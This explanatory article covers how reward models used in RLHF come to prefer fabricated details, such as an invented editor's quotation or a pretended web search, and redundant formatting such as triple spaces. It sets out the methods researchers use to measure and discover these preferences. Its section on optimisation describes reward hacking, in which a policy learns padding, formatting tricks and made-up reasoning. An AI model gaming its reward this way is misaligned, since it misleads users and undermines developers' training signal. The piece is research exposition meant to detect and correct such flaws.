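# Do reward models prefer hallucinated content and redundant formatting to accurate, clean responses?

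## What is a reward model, and when is one of its preferences a mistake?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward. Developers train it on records of which responses people preferred, so that it gives higher numbers to responses people are more likely to choose. They then use the numbers to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful because most people can say which of two answers they like better, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer.

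Saying that a reward model prefers one response to another means only that it gives that response a higher score. Some of these preferences are odd. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) compared two versions of an answer to a question about whether a military takeover after an election can ever stabilise a country. Both versions warned of the risks to democratic governance in the same words, but one had normal spacing and the other had three spaces between words. Skywork-V2-8B, an openly downloadable reward model that was then first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, gave the version with extra spaces the higher score. The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general language model, to compare the two. It picked the version with normal spacing and wrote that only the formatting differed.

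### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions and proceeds in three steps, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains in detail.

The first step is to collect comparisons. The language model writes several responses to one prompt, and people say which they prefer. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36.

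Next, developers train the reward model. They usually start with an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the whole text into a single number. Skywork-V2-8B began as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model.

In the last step developers train the policy, which is the field's name for the language model whose behaviour they want to change. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The algorithm maximises

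average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

where the reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this step. The KL term (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from that copy, and β sets the price of drifting. In production this is rarely a single pass. Teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

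RLHF is only one part of the training that follows pretraining. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a program to check the answer and reward the policy if it passes. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify. Preference training covers formatting, along with many claims that no program can verify.

### Reading a reward gap

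Most reward models rest on a statistical model of contests that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each contestant has a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its reward r, the formula becomes

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For each pair in the data, training then lowers the loss

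loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

averaged over all pairs. Some values, worked out from the two formulas:

| Reward of the chosen response minus reward of the rejected one | Predicted chance that people choose it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 8% | 2.58 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2.5 | 92% | 0.08 |

The loss is largest when the model gives a much higher reward to the response that people rejected, so those pairs change the model's parameters the most. The formula's only evidence is which response people chose, and it has no term for whether a response is true. If labellers chose a response because of an invented quotation, the loss still falls as the reward for that response rises.

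The formula also uses only differences between rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that adding 100 to the reward of every response to a given prompt would leave the predicted preferences unchanged. A reward of 8 therefore means nothing by itself. It is not the probability that the response is correct, and developers who want that probability must fit a separate calibration step, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). Averages can also mislead, because a mean gap of 1 can come from a gap of 1 on every prompt, or from +6 on half of them and −4 on the rest.

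Gaps from different reward models can't be compared, because the models score on different scales. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, measured how much the rewards of five models moved when a sentence about an occupation changed from "he" to "she". The average shift was 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM. This difference reflects the two models' scales and doesn't measure how much more biased one is than the other. To compare models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez count how often each one prefers one version of the sentence to the other, which doesn't depend on the scale.

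The percentages in the table hold only for models trained with the loss above, such as Skywork-V2-8B. Even for these models, a gap of 2.5 is a prediction about which response people prefer, and it can be wrong.

### Scalar models, judges and implicit rewards

Skywork-V2-8B is a scalar reward model, which means it takes a response and outputs a single number. Some variants first compute separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity (19 scores in ArmoRM's case) and then combine them.

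Developers can also skip the special training and ask a general large language model which response is better. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. Lambert reproduces the judge prompt from MT-Bench, a well-known chat evaluation. It instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, to disregard the length and order of the responses, and to end with a verdict of A, B or a tie. A judge can explain its reasons in words, which a scalar model cannot, but with this prompt it doesn't produce scores whose difference could be converted into a probability. Judges also have biases, which a policy trained on their verdicts may inherit.

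A third route hides the reward inside the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the same human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Anyone can still extract a reward from the result:

implicit reward = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

In words, a response scores high if training has made it much more probable. Computing the last term is infeasible because it would mean summing over every possible response. But both responses in a comparison share that term, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this step in full. The cancellation let Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) test DPO-trained chat models and ordinary reward models on the same pairs of responses in *RM-Bench*. Below, "preference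 model" means any model that ranks one response above another.

### Optimising against a score

A reward model can affect what users read even if nobody trains a policy on it. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. If sixteen candidates are about equally good, a small bonus for an irrelevant feature decides which one the user sees. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to search for inputs that make a model misbehave. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) gives these two uses as reasons to correct flaws in the reward model itself.

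Training a policy puts more pressure on the reward model, because the policy can learn to produce the rewarded feature in every response. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to capture, or while making it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), traces reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, responses with higher reward tend to be better. Further training moves the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the comparisons, where the reward model is extrapolating and superficial features can dominate the score. The survey lists padding, formatting tricks and made-up reasoning among the results.

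An odd preference in a reward model can thus lead to reward hacking, but it doesn't always. If a policy never writes triple spaces, a bonus for triple spaces has no effect on it.

### Errors, inventions and formatting

Complaints that reward models favour "hallucinations" or "style" run together several different things.

A factual error is a false claim that a reader could check. Liu and colleagues give the example of two one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The sentences differ only in the concept the experiment is said to illustrate, which is quantum superposition in the correct sentence and entanglement in the wrong one. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct sentence 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong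 sentence raised its reward to 4.66.

Fabricated detail is specific content with no basis in fact, such as an invented event, citation or quotation. In one test pair from Wang and colleagues, a user asks whether a newspaper corrected a poll only on its website. The original response says that it cannot provide information about specific articles. The altered one adds that the paper's editor-in-chief, a "Jane Doe", said "That's false." A reader can check a claim about superposition in any physics textbook, but there is no record of Jane Doe's remark to consult. An invented quotation may also support a conclusion that happens to be true. Fabrication deserves separate treatment from plain error because it makes a response look better researched than an honest admission of ignorance.

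Much formatting is useful, but how useful depends on what the reader is trying to do. Wang and colleagues measured how Skywork-V2-8B's reward changed when a rewriting model put a response into list form. The reward rose by an average of 2.30 on 64 requests for how-to guides, and by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, on 512 prompts from a broad mixture. Someone following a recipe or changing a tyre probably does want numbered steps, so there is no reason to call the increase on how-to guides a flaw. Preferring bullet points in a two-line message of condolence would be a mistake.

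Redundant formatting is spacing, markup or structure that adds nothing for the reader. Triple spaces are a very clear example. They don't mark emphasis, order or grouping, and it is hard to think of a prompt where they would help unless the user asked for them.

### When a preference counts as a mistake

The right spacing between words depends on what people want. A reward model is supposed to predict people's preferences, so its own preference is a mistake when it gives the higher reward to something that people, on reflection, do not want.

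The qualification "on reflection" matters because a reward model can go wrong in two ways. It may mispredict what people would choose, or it may correctly predict hasty choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a theoretical analysis published in 2026, describes a systematic bias in a learned reward as a statistical footprint of the feedback. If the reward came from a checking program instead, the same bias would mean that someone had specified the check badly.

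Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives the hasty case a precise form. Let the deliberative reward be the value a person would assign after weighing everything relevant. In Xing's model the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal

default + attention × difference in deliberative reward

where the default covers habits such as a liking for familiar formats. Suppose a true, plain response beats a false, handsomely formatted one by 2 on the deliberative scale. Labellers are busy, so attention is only 0.5, and the format gives the false response a head start of 1.5. The log-odds for the true response are 0.5 × 2 − 1.5 = −0.5, and about 62% of labellers pick the false one. A Bradley–Terry reward model can reproduce choices of this sort perfectly. More labels of the same kind would only make it more certain of the wrong ranking.

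Xing also separates comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden. Both can split labellers evenly, and a standard reward model treats both as a small gap in value. Invented quotations fit the hidden case, since labellers have to search to expose one. Triple spaces are visible at a glance, so a reward model that favours them has more likely mispredicted people's preferences than learned from labellers who overlooked the spaces.

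Some researchers doubt that labels record preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that, for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. But that result concerns contested value judgements, and they accept that people probably hold stable preferences where one response is clearly better. One response does seem clearly better when the difference is spacing or made-up quotations.

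For questions with a known answer, researchers can set the standard in advance without polling people. Fein and colleagues require that a reward model competent at the task rank a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, both of these above a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. Any other order is a mistake by definition.

Other cases are debatable. Wang and colleagues found that when users ask about conspiracy theories, Skywork-V2-8B prefers responses that suggest speaking to a mental health professional if the topic is distressing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually preferred responses without that advice, and the researchers kept the preference on their list of biases after reviewing the candidates by hand. Yet many readers might find the suggestion kind, or at least harmless, while few would say that of triple spaces.

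## How is one preference of a reward model measured?

The obvious way to learn whether a reward model prefers long answers is to sort a pile of responses into long and short and compare the average rewards. But long answers differ from short ones in content too. They tend to include more facts and more examples, so a reward model that ignored length altogether could still score them higher. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, call this comparison the naive method:

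naive estimate = average reward of responses with the attribute − average reward of responses without it

An attribute is any describable feature that a response has or lacks. Collecting more responses doesn't help, because the responses with the attribute and those without it still differ in the same ways.

Reber and colleagues tested how far off the naive method can be in a case where they knew the right answer. They misspelled some words in film reviews, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. Then they measured how starting with a vowel affected the reward from an open reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. The first letter should make practically no difference, but the naive estimate was negative and fell further as they added more typos, because the model gives lower rewards to misspelled text.

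Studying individual responses closely isn't much more reliable. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o pairs of responses, told it which one a reward model had scored higher, and asked for features that explained the difference in score. For one small Skywork model, adding the feature GPT-4o named to the lower-scoring response raised its reward only about half the time.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues give a definition of bias strength that resembles the naive method but compares only responses to the same prompt:

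average over prompts of (expected reward of a response with A − expected reward of a response without A)

They consider this definition natural but did not use it, because some attributes are very rare. None of the responses they sampled on political topics had triple spaces, so there would have been nothing to average. Two responses to the same prompt can also differ in content, so the original problem would remain.

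### Counterfactual pairs

The alternative is to edit a response so that one attribute changes and everything else stays put. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. Wang and colleagues measure a preference of Skywork-V2-8B in four steps:

1. They generate prompts on a single topic, such as questions about plausible events that never happened, and sample responses from six open language models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters.
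2. Another language model, the rewriter, edits each response to add the attribute. Its instructions demand a minimal change that keeps the approximate length, style and tone, and that leaves even the response's mistakes alone.
3. The reward model scores both versions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reference judge, says which version is better.

The scores and verdicts give two numbers for an attribute A:

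R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A)

J(A) = average verdict, where a verdict is 1 if the judge prefers the version with A, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise

For an attribute A, R(A) is the bias strength and J(A) is the judge win rate. Wang and colleagues call A a bias when R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning the reward model favors A but the judge does not.

One of their candidates shows how this works. On the questions about made-up events, they tested responses that pretend to have just run a search and report what it found. The numbers in this table are invented, and the last column is for later:

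| Prompt | Reward without the fake search | Reward with it | Difference | Judge prefers | Most people prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 6.0 | +2.9 | without | without |
| 2 | −0.4 | 1.9 | +2.3 | with | with |
| 3 | 5.2 | 4.6 | −0.6 | without | without |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.4 | +1.4 | tie | without |

The differences add up to 6.0, so R(A) is 6.0 / 4 = 1.5. The judge's verdicts are 0, 1, 0 and 0.5, so J(A) is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. The fake search would count as a bias on these four pairs, but four pairs are too few to prove much, and the actual result for this attribute was different.

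### Rewriting twice

When a language model rewrites a text to change one attribute, it can change others too. GPT-4o tends to correct typos even when told to change only the first letter. Reber and colleagues give the example of a badly misspelled review that begins with "It" and has a reward of −7.6. They asked GPT-4o for a version that doesn't begin with a vowel. It produced one that begins with "Great to see" and has the spelling corrected, and the reward rose to −5.6. The reward rose because the typos were gone, but a comparison of these two texts suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

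Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. They asked GPT-4o to turn the second text back into one that begins with a vowel. The result began "It was great to see", its spelling was still correct, and its reward was −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten texts gives a difference of 0, which is right. For a response that starts out with the attribute, the two estimates are

single rewrite: reward(original) − reward(rewrite without A)

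double rewrite: reward(rewrite of the rewrite, with A again) − reward(rewrite without A)

For a response that initially lacks the attribute, researchers reverse the procedure. Averaging over all responses gives the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, or RATE. Researchers can also average the two groups separately, because removing the attribute from responses that have it may change the reward by a different amount than adding it to responses that lack it.

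The cancellation is exact on average under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the edit, so it must fix typos as readily when adding the attribute as when removing it. Second, the reward must be a sum in which those changes contribute the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. Neither assumption will hold perfectly in practice, but in the film-review test the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate drifted further from zero as typos increased. In a second test, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should also be about zero. They selected reviews so that a growing share of the long ones were positive. The naive estimate changed as that share grew, but the double-rewrite estimate did not.

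The correction also changes conclusions about real reward models. Reber and colleagues found that the naive method gave much larger effects for length than RATE did across the models they tested. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. The extra work is cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

In Wang and colleagues' formal definition, the rewriter produces both versions of a text, but to save money they used the unchanged original as the version without the attribute. Any other change the rewriter makes therefore also counts towards R(A). To guard against this, they repeat the measurement with three rewriters from different companies: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. This protects against changes that only one rewriter tends to make, but not against changes that all three tend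 to make.

He and colleagues deal with the problem differently, by editing in both directions. They add the feature to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one, and accept the feature only if adding it raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. Of GPT-4o's proposed explanations for the small Skywork model, 35% passed this test. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a method for correcting reward models that learns from rewrites. It reserves a separate coordinate for changes that different kinds of rewrite have in common, so that these changes aren't mixed in with the attributes of interest.

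### Checking the edits

Researchers can partly test whether the edits worked as intended. Wang and colleagues first had GPT-5 mini look for each attribute before and after rewriting. Triple spaces went from 0% of responses to 99.2%, and uncited quotations from a named official or agency went from 1.6% to 98.4%. For some attributes, the two versions differed less clearly. A third of the responses to conspiracy believers already praised their vigilance before the rewriter added such praise, so the "without" versions of those responses also contained it. Such pairs probably pull the measured effect towards zero.

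Over 4,320 responses, the reward differences from any two rewriters had a correlation of between 0.51 and 0.53. That is clearly more than chance, but it means that one rewriter's results account for only about a quarter of the variation in another's. Even a striking counterfactual pair is weak evidence on its own, because the reward depends so much on how the rewriter worded the edit.

GPT-5 mini then graded the pairs from 1 to 10 on whether they differed only in the target attribute. At least 95% of each rewriter's pairs received a 9 or a 10, but GPT-5 mini was also one of the three rewriters, so it graded some of its own pairs. In the last check, one language model guessed the attribute from a pair, and another compared the guess with the actual target. Lenient grading is less likely to inflate this result. The guess was essentially right in 93% of cases.

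### From averages to a verdict

An average above zero can be due to chance, so Wang and colleagues run a t-test for each rewriter. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of an average at least this high if the true effect were zero. Each attribute then has three p-values, one per rewriter. Because one rewriter may have made a mistake, Wang and colleagues use a partial conjunction test to check whether the effect is real for at least two of the three. This test doubles the middle p-value.

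Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) explain the general version in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*. To claim an effect in at least u of N tests, a researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the u-th by (N − u + 1). With u = 2 and N = 3, the factor is 2. This corrects for the case where only one rewriter shows a real effect. The middle p-value can then be small only if at least one of the other two is small by luck, and having two chances at most doubles the probability of that. The argument works even when the tests are related, which matters here because all three rewriters edited the same responses.

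A second correction accounts for the number of attributes tested. Dror and colleagues point out that 100 tests of effects that don't exist will produce five false alarms on average at the usual threshold of 0.05. The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, which was 17 for the candidates that reached the final stage. Wang and colleagues then required a corrected p-value below 0.01 separately for the reward model and the judge.

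The fake search can now get its real verdict. These are the published averages, with 95% margins for the rewards:

| Rewriter | Bias strength | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +2.68 ± 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.19 ± 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.67 ± 0.40 | 0.34 |

The plain averages for the fake search are +1.18 and 0.45, so it satisfies the definition of a bias, but it fails both of the stricter statistical tests. On the reward side, the middle p-value is Grok's, at roughly 0.0006. Doubling it gives 0.0012, and multiplying by 17 gives about 0.02, which is in line with the published 0.021 and above the threshold of 0.01. On the judge's side, the corrected p-value is 1.0, since the judge clearly disfavored only Grok's versions.

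The number of tests to correct for is a judgement call, and it affected the result here. An appendix says the Bonferroni correction applies within each topic, but a factor of 17 reproduces the published figure. Only two candidates on this topic reached the final stage, and the reward side would have passed with a factor of 2.

The rule can also pass an attribute too easily. Because it tests the reward model and the judge separately, different rewriters can satisfy the two halves. One attribute that passed is encouraging a conspiracy believer to document observations and gather evidence. The reward model preferred it in the versions by GPT-5 mini (bias strength +1.73) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (+2.08) but not in Grok's (−0.17). Its win rate with the judge was below half in the versions by GPT-5 mini (0.32) and Grok (0.11) but not in Haiku's (0.55). Only GPT-5 mini's versions therefore showed the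 disagreement between reward model and judge that defines a bias. Triple spaces showed it with all three rewriters, each giving a bias strength of at least +1.00 and a judge win rate of 0.02.

### Measuring against people

The judge in this method is a stand-in for people, and Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, asked people directly. They used two measures:

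skew rate = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the attribute

miscalibration rate = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the choice of most human raters

In the invented table above, the reward model prefers the fake search on prompts 1, 2 and 4, so its skew rate is 75%. Prompt 2 is the only one where most people prefer it, so their skew rate is 25%. The reward model and the people disagree on prompts 1 and 4, so the miscalibration rate is 50%. Both measures only count pairs, so they don't depend on a model's reward scale, but a reward gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 10.

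Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. For each attribute, they took 100 queries and had GPT-4o produce pairs using a version of the double rewrite. Three people judged each pair. Most were crowdworkers in the United States and Britain, but the researchers themselves rated the vagueness pairs, which dealt with research on language processing. The researchers then compared the human majority's preferences with those of four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork collection of preference data, and three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

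On pairs designed to expose these weaknesses, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, only moderately better than the 50% expected by chance. This miscalibration rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness and lowest for lists. Reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%.

The flattery results show why both measures are needed. Reward models preferred the flattering version about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the pairs. The skew rates alone don't show this disagreement because they measure how often the flattering version is preferred, not in which pairs.

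Some of that disagreement must come from the raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so it can't fall below 67%. Three people choosing at random between two options would score 75% on average, or slightly less if they could also call a tie. The raters scored 85.7% on vagueness but only 74.1% on flattery and 71.9% on length. The majority vote on any one pair is therefore an unreliable standard for flattery and length, and even a perfect reward model would have shown considerable "miscalibration" against it. The high miscalibration on vagueness is harder to attribute to rater disagreement, though it rests on the researchers' own ratings.

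### One judge in place of many people

LLM judges also preferred the flattering version more often than people did, in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs compared with about 50%. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a similar bias, Wang and colleagues' method will tend to miss a reward model's bias towards flattery, because the judge will prefer the same responses.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction for an imperfect judge. It needs a sample of cases that people have labelled as well. Applied to counterfactual pairs, and leaving ties aside, it reads

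corrected rate = (J + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Here q1 is how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer the version with the attribute, and q0 is how often it agrees when they prefer the version without it. Suppose, for example, that q0 is 0.9 and q1 is 0.7. A judge win rate of 0.45 then becomes 0.35 / 0.6 = 0.58, which is above 0.5, so people like the attribute and the verdict of bias was wrong. In one of Lee and colleagues' illustrations, about 200 human labels are enough to narrow the interval around the corrected rate to a width of 0.1.

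Wang and colleagues argue that the choice of judge hardly matters because the biases they report are plainly undesirable, and they print sample pairs so that readers can check. This argument is convincing for extreme results. Triple spaces have a win rate of 0.02, so people could prefer them half the time only if the judge missed at least 96% of the cases where they did. The argument is weaker for an attribute such as opening with a promise of objective analysis "without personal or political bias", where the win rates lie between 0.36 and 0.41 and a modest error in the judge could erase the result.

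Fein and colleagues avoid the need for a judge by using questions with known answers. To test for length bias, they took school mathematics problems and prepared a correct solution of about 170 words, a padded version of about 480 words, and a wrong solution. A reward model unaffected by length should pick the correct solution over the wrong one equally often whether or not it is padded. An older model picked the correct solution more often when it was padded, while several newer ones picked it less often, so they were penalising length. The method doesn't extend to political opinions or condolence letters, which have no known correct answer.

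### Edits that change more than one thing

Rewriting twice removes the rewriter's habits, but not the other changes that come with adding the attribute. One attribute on Wang and colleagues' list is describing common mistakes that lead to the discovery of a misdeed. A sampled response to a question about sneaking into a concert was a five-word refusal. The version with the attribute has 29 words, despite the instruction to keep the length, and it offers information, which the original did not. The higher reward may be for the list of mistakes, for the extra length, or for saying anything beyond no. When Wang and colleagues tested invented details about fictitious events, they therefore told the rewriters not to change whether the response refuses or complies.

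Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that every edit of this kind also makes incidental changes in wording. They studied prompts to language models, not reward models. Swapping the patient's gender in medical exam questions changed 14.9% of a model's answers, but harmless paraphrasing changed 14.1%, so the first figure is weak evidence of gender bias. They recommend comparing any targeted edit with a harmless edit of about the same size. When they did this for an earlier study of medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant.

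This objection applies less to R(A) than to a count of changed answers, because R(A) keeps the sign of each difference, so random differences average out. Side effects that always shift the reward in the same direction do not average out, and added length may be one of them. A comparison with a harmless extra sentence would help show how much of the reward for an invented quotation is due to the quotation itself. Triple spaces hardly need this control, because inserting them does not change any words.

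### Averages that hide opposite effects

R(A) is an average reward gap, so opposite preferences can cancel out. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of triple spaces for each of their 20 topics. The bias strength was +2.37 when users wanted a conspiracy theory confirmed and −3.68 when they wanted a workplace email drafted. The mean across the 20 topics is 0.07, so the researchers would have found almost no preference about spacing if they had pooled all their prompts.

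## How can preferences that nobody suspected be found?

The measurements described so far test only attributes that somebody already had in mind. Researchers test reward models for length, lists and flattery because chatbots overdo all three, but they had no similar reason to test for triple spaces. Wang and colleagues therefore ask a language model to suggest attributes. They measure each suggestion with counterfactual pairs and use the results to get better suggestions. They run a separate search for each topic because a preference can reverse from one topic to another.

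### Breeding better guesses

The researchers wrote 20 topics by hand. Some are everyday chatbot uses, such as Python debugging, medical advice and workplace emails. Others are situations they thought might bring out odd behaviour, such as a user wanting a conspiracy theory confirmed. For each topic, one language model brainstormed concrete scenarios and another wrote several prompts per scenario. The researchers used synthetic prompts because they found it hard to sort public chat logs into coherent topics free of toxic material, and they acknowledge that real users may ask different things.

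Six open models answer the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scores the answers. The search then runs as follows:

1. A language model reads several responses to one prompt, sorted by reward, and proposes attributes that are more common at one end of the ranking. Proposals from many prompts go into one pool.
2. A language model groups the proposals that mean the same thing and keeps one from each group.
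3. GPT-5 mini adds each attribute to responses from a small batch of prompts. The reward model scores the results, and the attributes with the lowest bias strength drop out.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge, compares the pairs for the remaining attributes. Those with the highest judge win rate drop out.
5. A selection rule keeps the attributes that do best on the two measures together.
6. A language model that has the scores of each survivor and its ancestors writes four variations of it. Parents and variations go back to step 2.

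Computer scientists call this an evolutionary algorithm. The population starts at 64 attributes. Each of the first four rounds of measurement cuts it to 16, and the fifth cuts it to 10. The language model adds 16 × 4 = 64 new variations before every round except the first, so the search tries 64 + 4 × 64 = 320 attributes per topic. Measuring the reward first saves money, because calls to the judge were the main expense.

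In the proposal step, the researchers invert the rewards by subtracting each one from the highest in its group, so that 5, 3 and −1 become 0, 2 and 6. They then ask the language model which features are more common in the responses that now score low, which are the ones the reward model originally scored highest. This is meant to steer the language model towards features that people might dislike. If it were asked why the best responses were good, it would probably list virtues, which the judge would also favor. The researchers also keep their purpose, finding biases in reward models, out of the prompt, because the language model might otherwise repeat the biases that its training data already describes.

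### Selecting on two measures

A good candidate has a high bias strength and a low judge win rate, but how much of one is worth how much of the other? The selection rule avoids the question. One attribute dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The attributes that no other attribute dominates form the Pareto frontier. Here is an invented example:

| Attribute | Bias strength | Judge win rate | Dominated by |
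|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with a proverb | 2.0 | 0.40 | nothing |
| Repeats the question | 1.5 | 0.45 | ending with a proverb |
| Uses legal jargon | 1.2 | 0.10 | nothing |
| Thanks the user twice | 0.9 | 0.30 | using legal jargon |
| Switches to capitals midway | 0.1 | 0.02 | nothing |

The frontier consists of the proverb, the jargon and the capitals. If there is room for four attributes, the rule selects these three and then computes the frontier of the remaining attributes. Repeating the question and thanking the user twice are both on this second frontier, since neither dominates the other. Repeating the question takes the fourth place because it has the higher bias strength.

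The search keeps the capitals even though the reward model barely favors them, because the judge rates them so poorly. A variation might earn a higher reward while the judge still rates it poorly. The filters in steps 3 and 4 are lenient for the same reason. The first removes at most 40% of the attributes, and only those with a bias strength below zero. The second removes at most 30%, and only those with a win rate above 0.5. So when most attributes in a round have a bias strength below zero, some of them stay in. Two ancestors of the triple-space attribute stayed in this way, and a stricter filter would have ended that line of search before it reached spacing.

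### What the search turned up

After the last round, Wang and colleagues measure the ten remaining attributes again on fresh prompts, this time with all three rewriters. They keep the attributes that the reward model significantly prefers and the judge significantly disfavors, typically zero to five per topic. Then they read through these themselves and remove near-duplicates and any that people might want.

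This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 passed the stricter tests for both the reward model and the judge. The ten come from only five topics: made-up events, the model's own consciousness, politics, conspiracy theories and help with unethical behaviour. These four concern neither spacing nor invented evidence (the ranges cover the three rewriters):

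| Attribute | Topic | Bias strength | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains technical terms in brackets | The model's consciousness | 1.47 to 2.16 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
| Claims to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Praises the user's vigilance as responsible scepticism | Conspiracy theories | 0.24 to 1.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| Adds a short checklist for reporting the behaviour to the platform or police | Unethical behaviour | 0.58 to 2.07 | 0.12 to 0.33 |

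The judge disliked explanations of terms in brackets, even though they sound helpful, and the sample pairs show why. In one, a chatbot calls itself "a computer program (software algorithm)", where the bracketed words don't make the term any clearer.

One of the seven failures was ending an answer to a Python question with "Hope this helps!" This raised the reward by about 0.9 with every rewriter, but the judge showed no preference, with a win rate of exactly 0.50 each time. It is therefore a quirk of the reward model but not a bias by the study's definition.

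Four candidates failed on the reward side, and for all four, bias strength was highest when GPT-5 mini did the rewriting. The most extreme was writing long, multi-sentence bullets when a user wants TikTok ideas. Its bias strength was +6.37 with GPT-5 mini, but only +0.27 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and +0.99 with Grok 4.1 Fast. Across all 17 candidates, GPT-5 mini produced the highest bias strength 12 times, when chance would give about six. GPT-5 mini was the only rewriter during the search, so the search may have selected partly for the way GPT-5 mini edits, although GPT-5 mini may also make each attribute more prominent. Either way, it was worth using two other rewriters at the end.

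### Deep or flat?

A simpler plan would be to ask for 320 attributes at the start and measure them all once. Wang and colleagues compared this flat search with their own and with an intermediate version:

| Search | Attributes at the start | Rounds of measurement | Variations per survivor | Total tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 64 | 5 | 4 | 320 |
| Intermediate | 64 | 3 | 8 | 320 |
| Flat | 320 | 1 | none | 320 |

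In the flat search, a language model also wrote four variations of each of 64 initial attributes, but without any scores to guide it. Going by the published batch sizes, the two searches test similar numbers of attribute-prompt combinations, about 10,200 in the flat search and at most about 11,300 in the deep search. Any advantage of the deep search should therefore come mainly from feedback.

The researchers needed a way to score each search that would not reward it for finding ten wordings of the same bias. Their diversity-adjusted bias strength ignores attributes with a judge win rate above a chosen threshold and sorts the rest from the highest bias strength to the lowest. Then

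score = sum of bias strength × (1 − greatest similarity to any attribute higher on the list)

The similarities come from a text-embedding model, which turns each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Identical descriptions have a similarity of 1. Suppose a search finds three attributes with bias strengths of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. The second is nearly a paraphrase of the first, with a similarity of 0.9. The third differs more from the other two, and its highest similarity to either is 0.3. The score is 2.0 + 1.5 × 0.1 + 1.0 × 0.7 = 2.85, compared with a plain total of 4.5.

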